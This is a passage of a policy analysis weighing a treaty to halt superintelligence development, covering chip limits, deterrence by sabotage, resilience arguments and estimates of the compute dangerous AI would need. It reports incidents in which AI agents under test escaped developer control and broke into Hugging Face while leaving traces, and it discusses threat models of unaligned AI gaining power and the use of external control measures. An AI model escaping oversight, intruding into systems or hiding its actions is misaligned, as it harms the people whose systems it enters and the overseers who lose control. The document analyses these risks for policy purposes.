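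The book's limit on unmonitored chips is lower than the draft treaty's. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that individuals should not own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They say nine would cost at least $270,000. The draft treaty allows sixteen, which according to a note is twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" but probably still safe for some time.

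Lowering the limit from sixteen H100s to eight would increase the time needed to perform 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation from about two years to four. But if the compute requirement falls by two-thirds each year, eight months of progress would more than cancel this delay. Neither limit would affect someone with a single gaming card.

Falling compute requirements make the question of a treaty urgent. An essay in *Persuasion* warns that the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. Supporters of a treaty and people who think it will fail can both accept this, but they disagree about whether a delay of unknown length would justify the burdens of one.

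### Would the largest projects get there first?

A small group may eventually be able to build dangerous AI, but it need not be the first to do so. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the compute it already has. The developer with the most compute is therefore the first to gain a new capability, and it has a more capable system by the time a smaller developer catches up.

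If dangerous AI follows this pattern, governments could concentrate on a few very large projects at first, and might see evidence of danger before anyone else could reproduce the AI. The pattern fits methods that everyone can use and that improve with more compute. It may not hold if a small group finds a new method and keeps it secret. Even then, the first version of the method may be inefficient and need many chips. If so, the group would have to rent them or raise money, and somebody might notice. Byrnes's scenario requires both the discovery and the first working system to need little compute.

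The pattern is less reassuring if the largest projects cannot control what they build. The first dangerous system would then come from one of them, and the number of smaller developers behind it would hardly matter. The pattern would also be less reassuring under a treaty. If lawful training were capped at 10^24 FLOP, the largest lawful project could do no more training than sixteen unregistered H100s can do in two years, so the leader might be a developer violating the treaty.

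### Could earlier systems defend against later ones?

If large developers built powerful AI first and kept control of it, they might use it to protect everyone from the systems that came later. Vitalik Buterin makes an optimistic case for this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario he discusses, AI kills humanity with engineered diseases in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories by then, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. More advanced technology might detect a new pathogen and quickly adjust people's immune systems to fight it.

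Byrnes discusses a broader version of this argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An unaligned AI gains power by exploiting opportunities that nobody else has taken, such as poorly secured chips, profitable businesses and people who are easy to manipulate. Aligned AI systems could take these opportunities first or close them off, which would leave a new unaligned AI with few ways to gain power. A large developer with 100,000 H100s could also run more than 6,000 times as many copies of a system as someone with sixteen.

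That advantage is decisive only if both sides have similar algorithms. Byrnes replies that a much more capable newcomer would find opportunities that the defenders had never recognised. He thinks intermediate generations of AI would not help much, because at least one step between them would still be large enough for a new system to overpower everything before it. He has in mind a change from nearly useless AI to ASI within two years. If progress were slower, defenders would have more time to secure computers and adopt the new methods themselves, and Christiano's argument would be much stronger.

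Yudkowsky doubts that a system could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to protect the world. His example of a sufficient defence is an AI that destroys every GPU on Earth. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a defender would need to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. An AI that powerful would kill everyone if it were unaligned, so this defence depends on solving alignment, the problem that made a treaty seem necessary.

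Less drastic defences might be enough if the attacker were weaker than Yudkowsky assumes, but they have practical and legal problems. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Byrnes argued that attack may be easier than defence, that defenders may lack resources, and that people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI enough to let it act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI that obeys its owners would have to stay within the law, because the owners would be liable for what it did. It might not be allowed to break into a stranger's computers to stop a dangerous system that was under no such restriction.

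A halt would also leave the world with fewer defenses. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would have today's AI, their intelligence services and their armed forces, but none of the more powerful systems that Buterin expects to protect people. Relying on those systems means letting some developers continue and trusting them to keep control of what they build.

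## The case that states will not agree, or should choose other means

Some people would oppose a ban even if inspectors could find every chip. They doubt that rival governments will give up a technology that might let one of them dominate the other, or they think a ban would do more harm than the AI it prevented. Some would rather strengthen society's defences. Others expect the great powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and still others want democracies to get far enough ahead that they can slow down without losing their lead.

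### Building defences instead

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for stronger defences in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to change the world about as slowly. A new AI method may appear suddenly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to change how they work. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

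If harm comes mainly from the use of AI, governments can regulate each use as it arrives, and limits on training do little for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Astronomers knew which measurements to make and had years to make them, but nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system that does not exist yet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that being speculative or not yet immediate is no reason to give a risk low priority.

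Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, such as export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. They say such policies are hard to enforce because many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and because states can easily afford even the most expensive training run. They also think these policies make society more fragile. If most applications relied on a few companies' models, one flaw would affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers could study the models closely enough to make them safer. And a country that relied on keeping AI away from attackers would be unprepared when somebody leaked a model or an enemy trained one.

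The point about shared flaws applies better to licensing than to a complete halt. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone from building more powerful models, while leaving dozens of existing ones in use. The point about unprepared countries applies to both licensing and a halt.

The alternative is resilience, which means reducing the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of fraudulent emails. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the better defences are email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences and restricting access to dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI to find faults in their own software before attackers do.

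These measures would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. The essay also favours open-weight models, more competition between developers and several regulators instead of one, though it concedes that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. But governments could change course only for models that developers had not yet released.

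They argue that countries competing over AI have little reason to neglect safety, because most accidents hurt the country that allowed them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. This argument fails for an accident that could end human control everywhere. The essay also excludes military AI, though military rivalry is one of the main reasons to doubt that governments would stop. It is therefore a better argument that states do not need a ban than that they could never agree to one.

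### The resilience argument in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They report that Thompson agreed with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government powers, including the power to stop companies from selling dangerous products.

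They answer that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. But chips are a bottleneck for frontier training as long as it takes thousands of them. The lag of a few months also shows only how quickly rivals follow leaders who keep advancing. Scher and colleagues estimate that a joint American and Chinese halt would gain more than a few months.

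Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their own remedy, resilience, is difficult. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies to repair their systems. They say the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Doubts about government competence therefore count against resilience as well as against a ban. But resilience can fail in one place and still protect people elsewhere, whereas one undetected project could defeat a ban.

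They changed their position further after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, including one in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they admit that they had given too little attention to risks that arise while developers build and test a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The first admission matters most here because their case against limits on training had rested on the idea that danger comes mainly from use, and these agents did harm before anyone released them.

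Kapoor and Narayanan still think most of the framework has held up. The agents attracted attention while they were far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding what they had done. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their view that dangers will appear gradually, with time to respond. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they want far more investment in AI control, which means restricting what an agent can do from outside the model instead of relying on its training. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he still expected AI to transform society over decades.

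The incidents are some evidence that warnings will come gradually, but people are more likely to notice clumsy agents than careful ones. The incidents cannot show how capable a system must be before it stops leaving traces. The AI Futures Project also disputes that control is enough without alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that neither control nor alignment will stop malicious users, so they rely on society's other defences to do so. In 2025 they expected the same defences to help against misaligned AI. This is plausible if the AI is about as capable as a skilled criminal, but much less plausible if it is more capable than any government. Their main answer is that they do not expect such a system.

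### Deterrence without a treaty

Military rivalry might stop anyone from finishing an ASI, even if it also makes a treaty unlikely. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Peter Wildeford restates it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, their argument starts with the claim that the first state to build ASI could use it to improve its AI, cyber weapons and military research. That state might gain a decisive advantage even over rivals with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the ASI instead, its rivals would also be in danger.

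Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a state that expected this might not start the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by secretly spoiling a training run. Oscar Delaney's review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, describes the proposal's stronger options as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on chips and energy supplies.

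MAIM requires much less of governments than a treaty does. They would not have to trust each other. Nor would they have to agree that alignment is unsolved, because they would fear a rival that controlled its ASI as much as one that did not. The proposal could therefore work even with leaders who dismiss all of MIRI's arguments about loss of control.

MAIM also depends on several other conditions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, published in April 2025, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with most of them.

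The threat needs a red line, an event that everyone would recognise as justifying an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems at once. MIRI objects that developers approach this gradually, with each model doing a little more of the work, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks among its critical capabilities. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, so AI may soon reach one of the red lines, though no two governments have agreed where it is.

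A rival also has to see the line being crossed and have time to respond. Hendrycks thinks automated AI research would take months to produce a superintelligence and that other states would notice. MIRI cites people who think it could happen too quickly for that. Foreign spies would have to judge from a distance how close a developer is to the line, which its own staff struggle to measure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish work it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would amount to blackmail.

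Sabotage may also fail. If someone spoils a training run, the developer can resume from a saved copy of the model. Destroying equipment is hard too, since even the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips may also be spread across sites with different owners and designs, and staff can switch off the power when they notice an attack. MIRI's author had taken part in simulations in which teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other. Both sides' projects slowed down, but the author had never seen sabotage or even air strikes stop a project. The author admits this is weak evidence because there were few games. The players' beliefs about sabotage presumably also influenced the results.

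A delay may not be enough to deter a state that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. Suppose its leaders value success at 100 and would lose 1 if sabotage stopped the project. If *q* is the chance that sabotage stops it, they expect:

100 × (1 − *q*) − 1 × *q*

This is positive unless *q* is above 99%. If a failed project also led to a wider attack in which they lost 100, sabotage would need to succeed only half the time to deter them. The numbers are invented, and cautious leaders might hold back even if sabotage were much less likely to succeed, especially if they feared losing control of their own ASI. But the calculation shows why MIRI expects deterrence to shift from attacks on data centres to threats of general war, which are more dangerous for everyone.

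Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They maintain that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could make the resulting stand-off stable. They may well be right that states would attempt sabotage, but that doesn't mean sabotage would stop an ASI project. If states attack each other's projects while continuing to build their own, the stand-off is not much safer than a race.

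MIRI would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that house them. Inspectors and satellites can see these sites, which take a long time to rebuild. This threat would be close to the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft, which also permits attacks on data centres as a last resort. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise wrote in *Time* that countries that signed a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

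The treaty and the threat of sabotage share weaknesses. If sabotage only causes delay, it will not save a treaty after a powerful member leaves. If states are too suspicious to accept inspectors under a treaty, they are unlikely to accept them under threat of attack. Under the treaty, though, members would know from its register where most of the chips were. Both plans also need large targets. A threat to bomb data centres would not deter a group with sixteen chips, so deterrence between great powers would fail at about the same point as chip controls.

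### Getting ahead in order to slow down

A state that cannot trust its rivals might prefer to stay ahead of them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the United States and the West must keep control of the direction of AI, and must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. In the cautious version of this strategy, export controls keep the best chips from China while American companies build up a lead, and the companies use that lead to work on safety when their systems become dangerous. The plan does not depend on an adversary's promises, and it leaves decisions about the most powerful AI to governments that voters can remove.

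The table shows how long a leader with a six-month lead stays ahead if it slows down to be more cautious while its rival continues at the leader's old speed. The leader's progress is measured by how long the same progress would have taken at full speed.

| Leader's speed after slowing | Time until the rival catches up | Progress the leader makes | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 6 months | None | 6 months |
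| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |

The leader gains six months in every case. It can spread those months over a longer period, but it cannot gain more without falling behind. If making ASI safe takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it could, a six-month lead hardly matters. The lead is useful only if the safety work is nearly finished or if AI can do most of it very quickly.

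A larger lead would help, but export controls may not be able to produce one. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the controls as a modest and defensible policy, but they think nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, partly because open-weight models follow the frontier closely. Scher and colleagues give a similar estimate, around six months, for a pause by the United States alone. A rival that had been copying the leader might fall further behind, since it would have less to copy once the leader slowed down. But a rival might also work harder if it saw a chance to win.

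The plan therefore works only if the rival stays behind and the leader knows how large its lead is. A rival that hides its progress or steals a model could erase the lead before anyone noticed. The leader also has to recognise when to slow down, which is as hard as recognising the red line in MAIM. It could waste its lead by slowing down for systems that were never dangerous, or slow down only after building one it cannot control. American companies would also have to slow down together. MIRI suggests that governments might let their companies press ahead for fear that any interference would make them lose the race.

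If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a rival that saw the United States pulling far ahead would have more reason to sabotage American projects. American leaders could promise to use their lead only for safety, but China would have to trust that promise at the critical moment, and the strategy assumes that neither side can rely on the other's word.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

People who fear ASI may also fear a government powerful enough to prevent it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that serious enforcement would lead officials to license models, restrict open-weight releases and decide what research people could share. They expect these powers to last, because other technologies with dangerous uses will follow AI. They recall that the US government once tried to control encryption by restricting exports, proposing a backdoor for officials and opening a criminal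 investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later executive decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The belief that ASI would probably kill everyone is controversial.

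Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls to say where they would stop. Scher and colleagues' draft gives unusually specific answers, but its limits might have to become stricter as algorithms improve. The supervision of researchers it proposes is already close to what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

Inspections of very large data centres affect few people directly, but if a gaming card were enough to build dangerous AI, officials would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. As the compute requirement falls, the objection from liberty becomes stronger and enforcement becomes harder.

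Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race to ASI would be more likely to end in authoritarian rule. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument supports this, because a government or company that controlled the first ASI might be able to dominate everyone else. No court or rival state could then stop it. Treaty inspectors would have a lot of power too, but member states could still change the rules or leave. If nobody could control the ASI, humans would lose power altogether.

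This is a good reply to people who think ASI is possible, but it does not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who see only the drawbacks of inspectors. They reject using probability estimates to settle the matter, because there are no similar past events to learn from and no precise model of the risk. They prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. A ban does badly on this test if AI is a normal technology, because people would lose medicines and other benefits for nothing, but open-weight releases do badly if it is not. Governments can at least repeal a ban, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments readily give up new powers.

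The same objection applies to some of the alternatives. A democratic lead would give one country, and probably a few of its companies, control of the most powerful AI, and citizens of other countries could not vote on its use. MAIM would require governments to restrain their own developers and spy intensively on foreign ones. Resilience concentrates much less power, although officials would still need records of who buys dangerous materials and how people misuse AI. But it leaves companies free to keep building more powerful systems, so it offers little protection against whoever might control the first ASI.

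## How much compute dangerous AI would take

Bans, threats of sabotage and export controls all work better if dangerous AI takes a lot of compute. Nobody knows how much it takes, because nobody has built it. Researchers have made estimates by comparing AI with the human brain and by extrapolating from how language models improve as they grow. Most of them wanted to predict when AI would transform the economy, so they estimated the compute for "transformative AI" (roughly AGI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could take over the world might need more compute.

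### From running a brain to training one

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything the brain can do. The method he trusted most starts from the brain's mechanisms, such as its synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2×10^15 signals a second. The FLOP per second needed then depends on how many operations a computer takes to reproduce the effect of one signal.

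Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second plausible for the compute needed to match the human brain. He also talked to more than thirty experts and tried other methods, such as comparing parts of the visual system with software that does similar work. He concluded that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

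A single H100 can exceed 10^15 FLOP per second, so it may already match a brain's raw speed, though perhaps not its memory. But Carlsmith's figures assume that the right software exists, and he warned that it might be very hard to create. With current methods, creating it means training a model. An image classifier he mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took 10^19, a billion times as many.

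His colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, converted running estimates into training totals. The simplest conversion assumes that AI learns as efficiently as a person, who takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become fully productive:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range of running speeds would give 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Cotra thought 10^24 was probably about a thousand times too low, so she raised this estimate to about 10^27 FLOP. Her reason was that AI needs much more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also inherit some knowledge from evolution that a model has to learn.

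She put more trust in a calculation based on neural networks. It assumes a model that runs at about 10^16 FLOP per second and has about 3×10^14 parameters. Larger networks need more training examples, and the cost of each example depends on how long the model has to act before it finds out how well it did. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait for years. Suppose the model needs 10^15 examples, about three for each parameter:

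One second per example: 10^16 × 1 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP

Four months per example: 10^16 × 10^7 × 10^15 = 10^38 FLOP

Cotra's own neural-network estimates cover about the same range. The running speed is almost the same as Carlsmith's, but the training total rises from 10^24 to as much as 10^38 FLOP, depending on how efficiently the AI learns and how long it waits for feedback.

For her highest estimate, she assumed that developers would have to repeat evolution. Animals have had nervous systems for about 10^16 seconds, and she guessed that their brains together performed 10^25 FLOP per second, mostly in tiny worms. The total is 10^41 FLOP. The table gives her estimates and how likely she thought each was to be right.

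| Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | about 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short examples | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Information in the human genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium examples | between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long examples | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | about 10^41 | 10% |
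| More than any of these | above 10^41 | 10% |

The genome figure is a rough calculation that assumes one five-year example for each byte of the genome. The probabilities are Cotra's personal judgments. She ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. She reasoned that if transformative AI took so little compute, some company would probably have built it already.

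### Imitating an expert

The research group Epoch AI based its estimate on language models instead of biology. Its method, the Direct Approach, comes from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from another expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the person it imitates. They then use a scaling law to estimate how much training such an imitation would take:

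excess error = A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and *A* and *B* are constants. The excess error is the part of a model's prediction error that a perfect model would avoid. Halving it doubles the amount of text a judge has to read before recognising the model, but takes about 7.7 times as many parameters and 11.9 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so it rises about 91-fold.

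The result therefore depends heavily on how long the imitation has to last and how good people are at spotting it. Epoch AI had a scientific paper in mind, and assumed that the model would have to fool a judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. It also guessed that a human judge would need about 53 times as much text as a perfect statistical judge to spot the model, but thought that 10 or 290 times was possible. If people are ten times better at spotting a model than Epoch AI assumed, the compute requirement is about three million times higher.

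*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This kind of estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a model can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. For example, a Go program can play superbly and still be easy to distinguish from a human player. Epoch AI lowered its estimates to allow for this. Its model then gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2029. Epoch AI presented these figures as an illustration of where trends led, not as its considered view.

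It is too early to judge that forecast, but the method now applies to less of what developers do, because they increasingly use reinforcement learning and a model trained that way does not have to work like a person.

### How the estimates have fared

Cotra combined her estimates with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and concluded that transformative AI would probably arrive in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared her assumptions with later data. She had been close on spending and chip prices, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later figure was about 200%. When another forecaster corrected the rates in a newer version of her model, its prediction moved from 2043 to 2030.

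The correction concerns only how fast developers are approaching the requirement. Today's largest training runs give some evidence of how far they still have to go. The largest published estimate is about 5×10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Leading developers do not disclose the training compute of their closed models, and there are no comparable public estimates for their 2026 models, so the true record may be higher.

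If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to using about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That figure is a hundred times Cotra's estimate based on a human lifetime, yet Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so her lifetime estimate was probably too low for this kind of AI. Her estimate for neural networks with short examples was less than a hundred times that figure, and her estimate for long examples was nearly a billion times it. Governments would have to act very soon if the short-example estimate is right, but could probably wait for years if the long-example estimate is.

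The models' abilities help somewhat in choosing between these cases. Alexander cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI, which show how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. By 2026, the best models could do tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a day. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI would have to handle projects lasting weeks or months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

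In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the compute needed for that system will matter more to a treaty than the compute needed for ASI itself, because the system might find a way to build ASI with less.

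### What past training runs can rule out

No model has ended human control, so dangerous AI probably takes more than 5×10^26 FLOP with the methods used for Grok 4. This lower bound is weak. Someone may find a better way to use an existing model, and MIRI thought in 2025 that frontier models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, including automated AI research. The bound also applies only to the combinations of data and training that developers have tried.

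There is no lower bound on the compute that an undiscovered method might need. Byrnes's guess that a gaming GPU would be enough concerns a different kind of learning algorithm, so failures with language models cannot refute it. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Cotra's forecast. He expected a new approach to make her calculations irrelevant, much as missing ideas mattered more than materials in the early attempts to build aeroplanes. Alexander replies that no such change had happened by 2026. That supports Cotra's assumption that progress would be smooth, but six years of smooth progress cannot rule out a later discovery.

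Carlsmith's central estimate gives Byrnes's argument from the brain some support. If the estimate is right, a person learns to do skilled work with about 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than xAI used for Grok 4. But people start with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much compute it would take to reproduce that advantage.

### Getting more out of a trained model

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a finished system can do. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. On some science and mathematics tests, this improved scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Such models also do better when they can use more tokens for each answer, so a user can improve their performance after training by using more inference compute.

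The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this could undermine thresholds based on training compute. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). He did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, but the conclusions are his own. He grouped models by training compute and used public test results to compare their scores at the same number of inference tokens.

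Extra tokens improved scores by less and less, and eventually stopped helping, in models from every period studied, although newer models usually benefited from more tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to get 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

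That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Both figures are within an earlier estimate that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference. If each tenfold cut requires 14 to 25 times as many tokens, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many to match one trained with 10^27, though the extra tokens would probably stop helping long before that.

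Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests, but the research needed to build ASI would presumably be difficult, so the results are mildly reassuring. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful but should allow for what a model can gain at inference.

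The evidence is thin. The figure of 14 comes from one score on one test, and outsiders have estimated the training compute of most closed models with a wide margin of error. Most of the test questions have answers that are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla also did not study running a model many times and keeping only the best result, which might work well for AI research because a computer can often test whether an idea works.

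He is more worried about another of Ord's arguments. A developer could let a model think for a long time, collect its best answers, and train a new model of similar size to produce answers of that quality quickly. The new model could then also think for a long time and produce better data for training the next one. Google DeepMind used a similar method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

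This cycle requires cheap inference, which is getting much cheaper. Developers now make models smaller than would be best if only training mattered, partly so that they cost less to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of getting a given score on a standard set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, though his other calculations range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. He could not tell from public data whether any developer had made the cycle work. If one did, much of the compute would go into generating data, and a limit that counted only training runs would not cover that compute.

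### Tools, secrets and small groups

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a wider range of improvements that need no new base model. Besides extra inference, they discuss scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or divides work among several copies of it. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also discuss assets the original developer never had, such as a government's classified data. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

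Extra inference can also help weaker models catch up. With a new technique, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba did about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments cannot rely mainly on testing and restricting a model before its release, because its developer cannot foresee everything that users will add. They recommend continuing to monitor models after release and, if feasible, monitoring cloud computing for signs of misuse.

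They argue this from examples and do not measure how much each kind of improvement adds. They also do not discuss FLOP thresholds specifically, though the same reasoning applies to those thresholds. They acknowledge that many of the most impressive systems use frontier models, which suggests that the base model still limits what scaffolding can achieve. They reply that more people will be able to do dangerous things even if the best systems improve no faster.

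That is a good reply if the danger is a criminal with a moderately capable model. A treaty against ASI depends more on what the best systems can do, and the base model still seems to matter most for those systems. But the evidence comes from models far from ASI, so it cannot show how much scaffolding would add to a model able to design its own scaffolding.

### Running a dangerous model

Anyone who obtains the weights of a dangerous model that has already been trained needs only enough compute to run it. Cotra's transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP per second to run, which ten H100s could provide at 50% utilisation if they had enough memory. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train such a model in 100 days.

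| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Train with 10^31 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for short examples | 1.2 billion |
| Train with 5×10^26 FLOP, as for Grok 4 | 58,000 |
| Run one copy | 10 |

The gap is also large for models that already exist. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes roughly 10^10 FLOP. Training it took as much compute as generating about 500 trillion tokens.

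A thief could therefore run one copy of a dangerous model on fewer chips than the sixteen the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. Running a thousand copies would take 10,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. The developer could run 5,800 copies on the chips it had just used for training, and would not have to hide anything.

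## How fast the requirement falls

How long a training limit stays safe depends on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In the slowest of the main estimates, that compute falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, and in the fastest it falls to a sixtieth.

### Two ways of measuring it

While methods stay the same, training AI models with more compute gives them more ability, so they lie along a rising line on a graph of ability against training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left. If developers can do with 10^24 FLOP what used to take 3×10^24, their methods have become three times as efficient.

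Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate this shift from published models. The simpler one is to pick a level of ability and record the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, but the result often depends on a handful of models. The other is to fit a formula relating ability to compute and time across many models, which can mislead if the formula is wrong.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on predicting standard collections of text. They started with a scaling law, a formula that relates accuracy to a model's parameters and training data. They let each parameter and each word of data count for a little more every year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fit the results. The compute needed for a given accuracy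 halved about every eight months, so it fell roughly threefold each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year.

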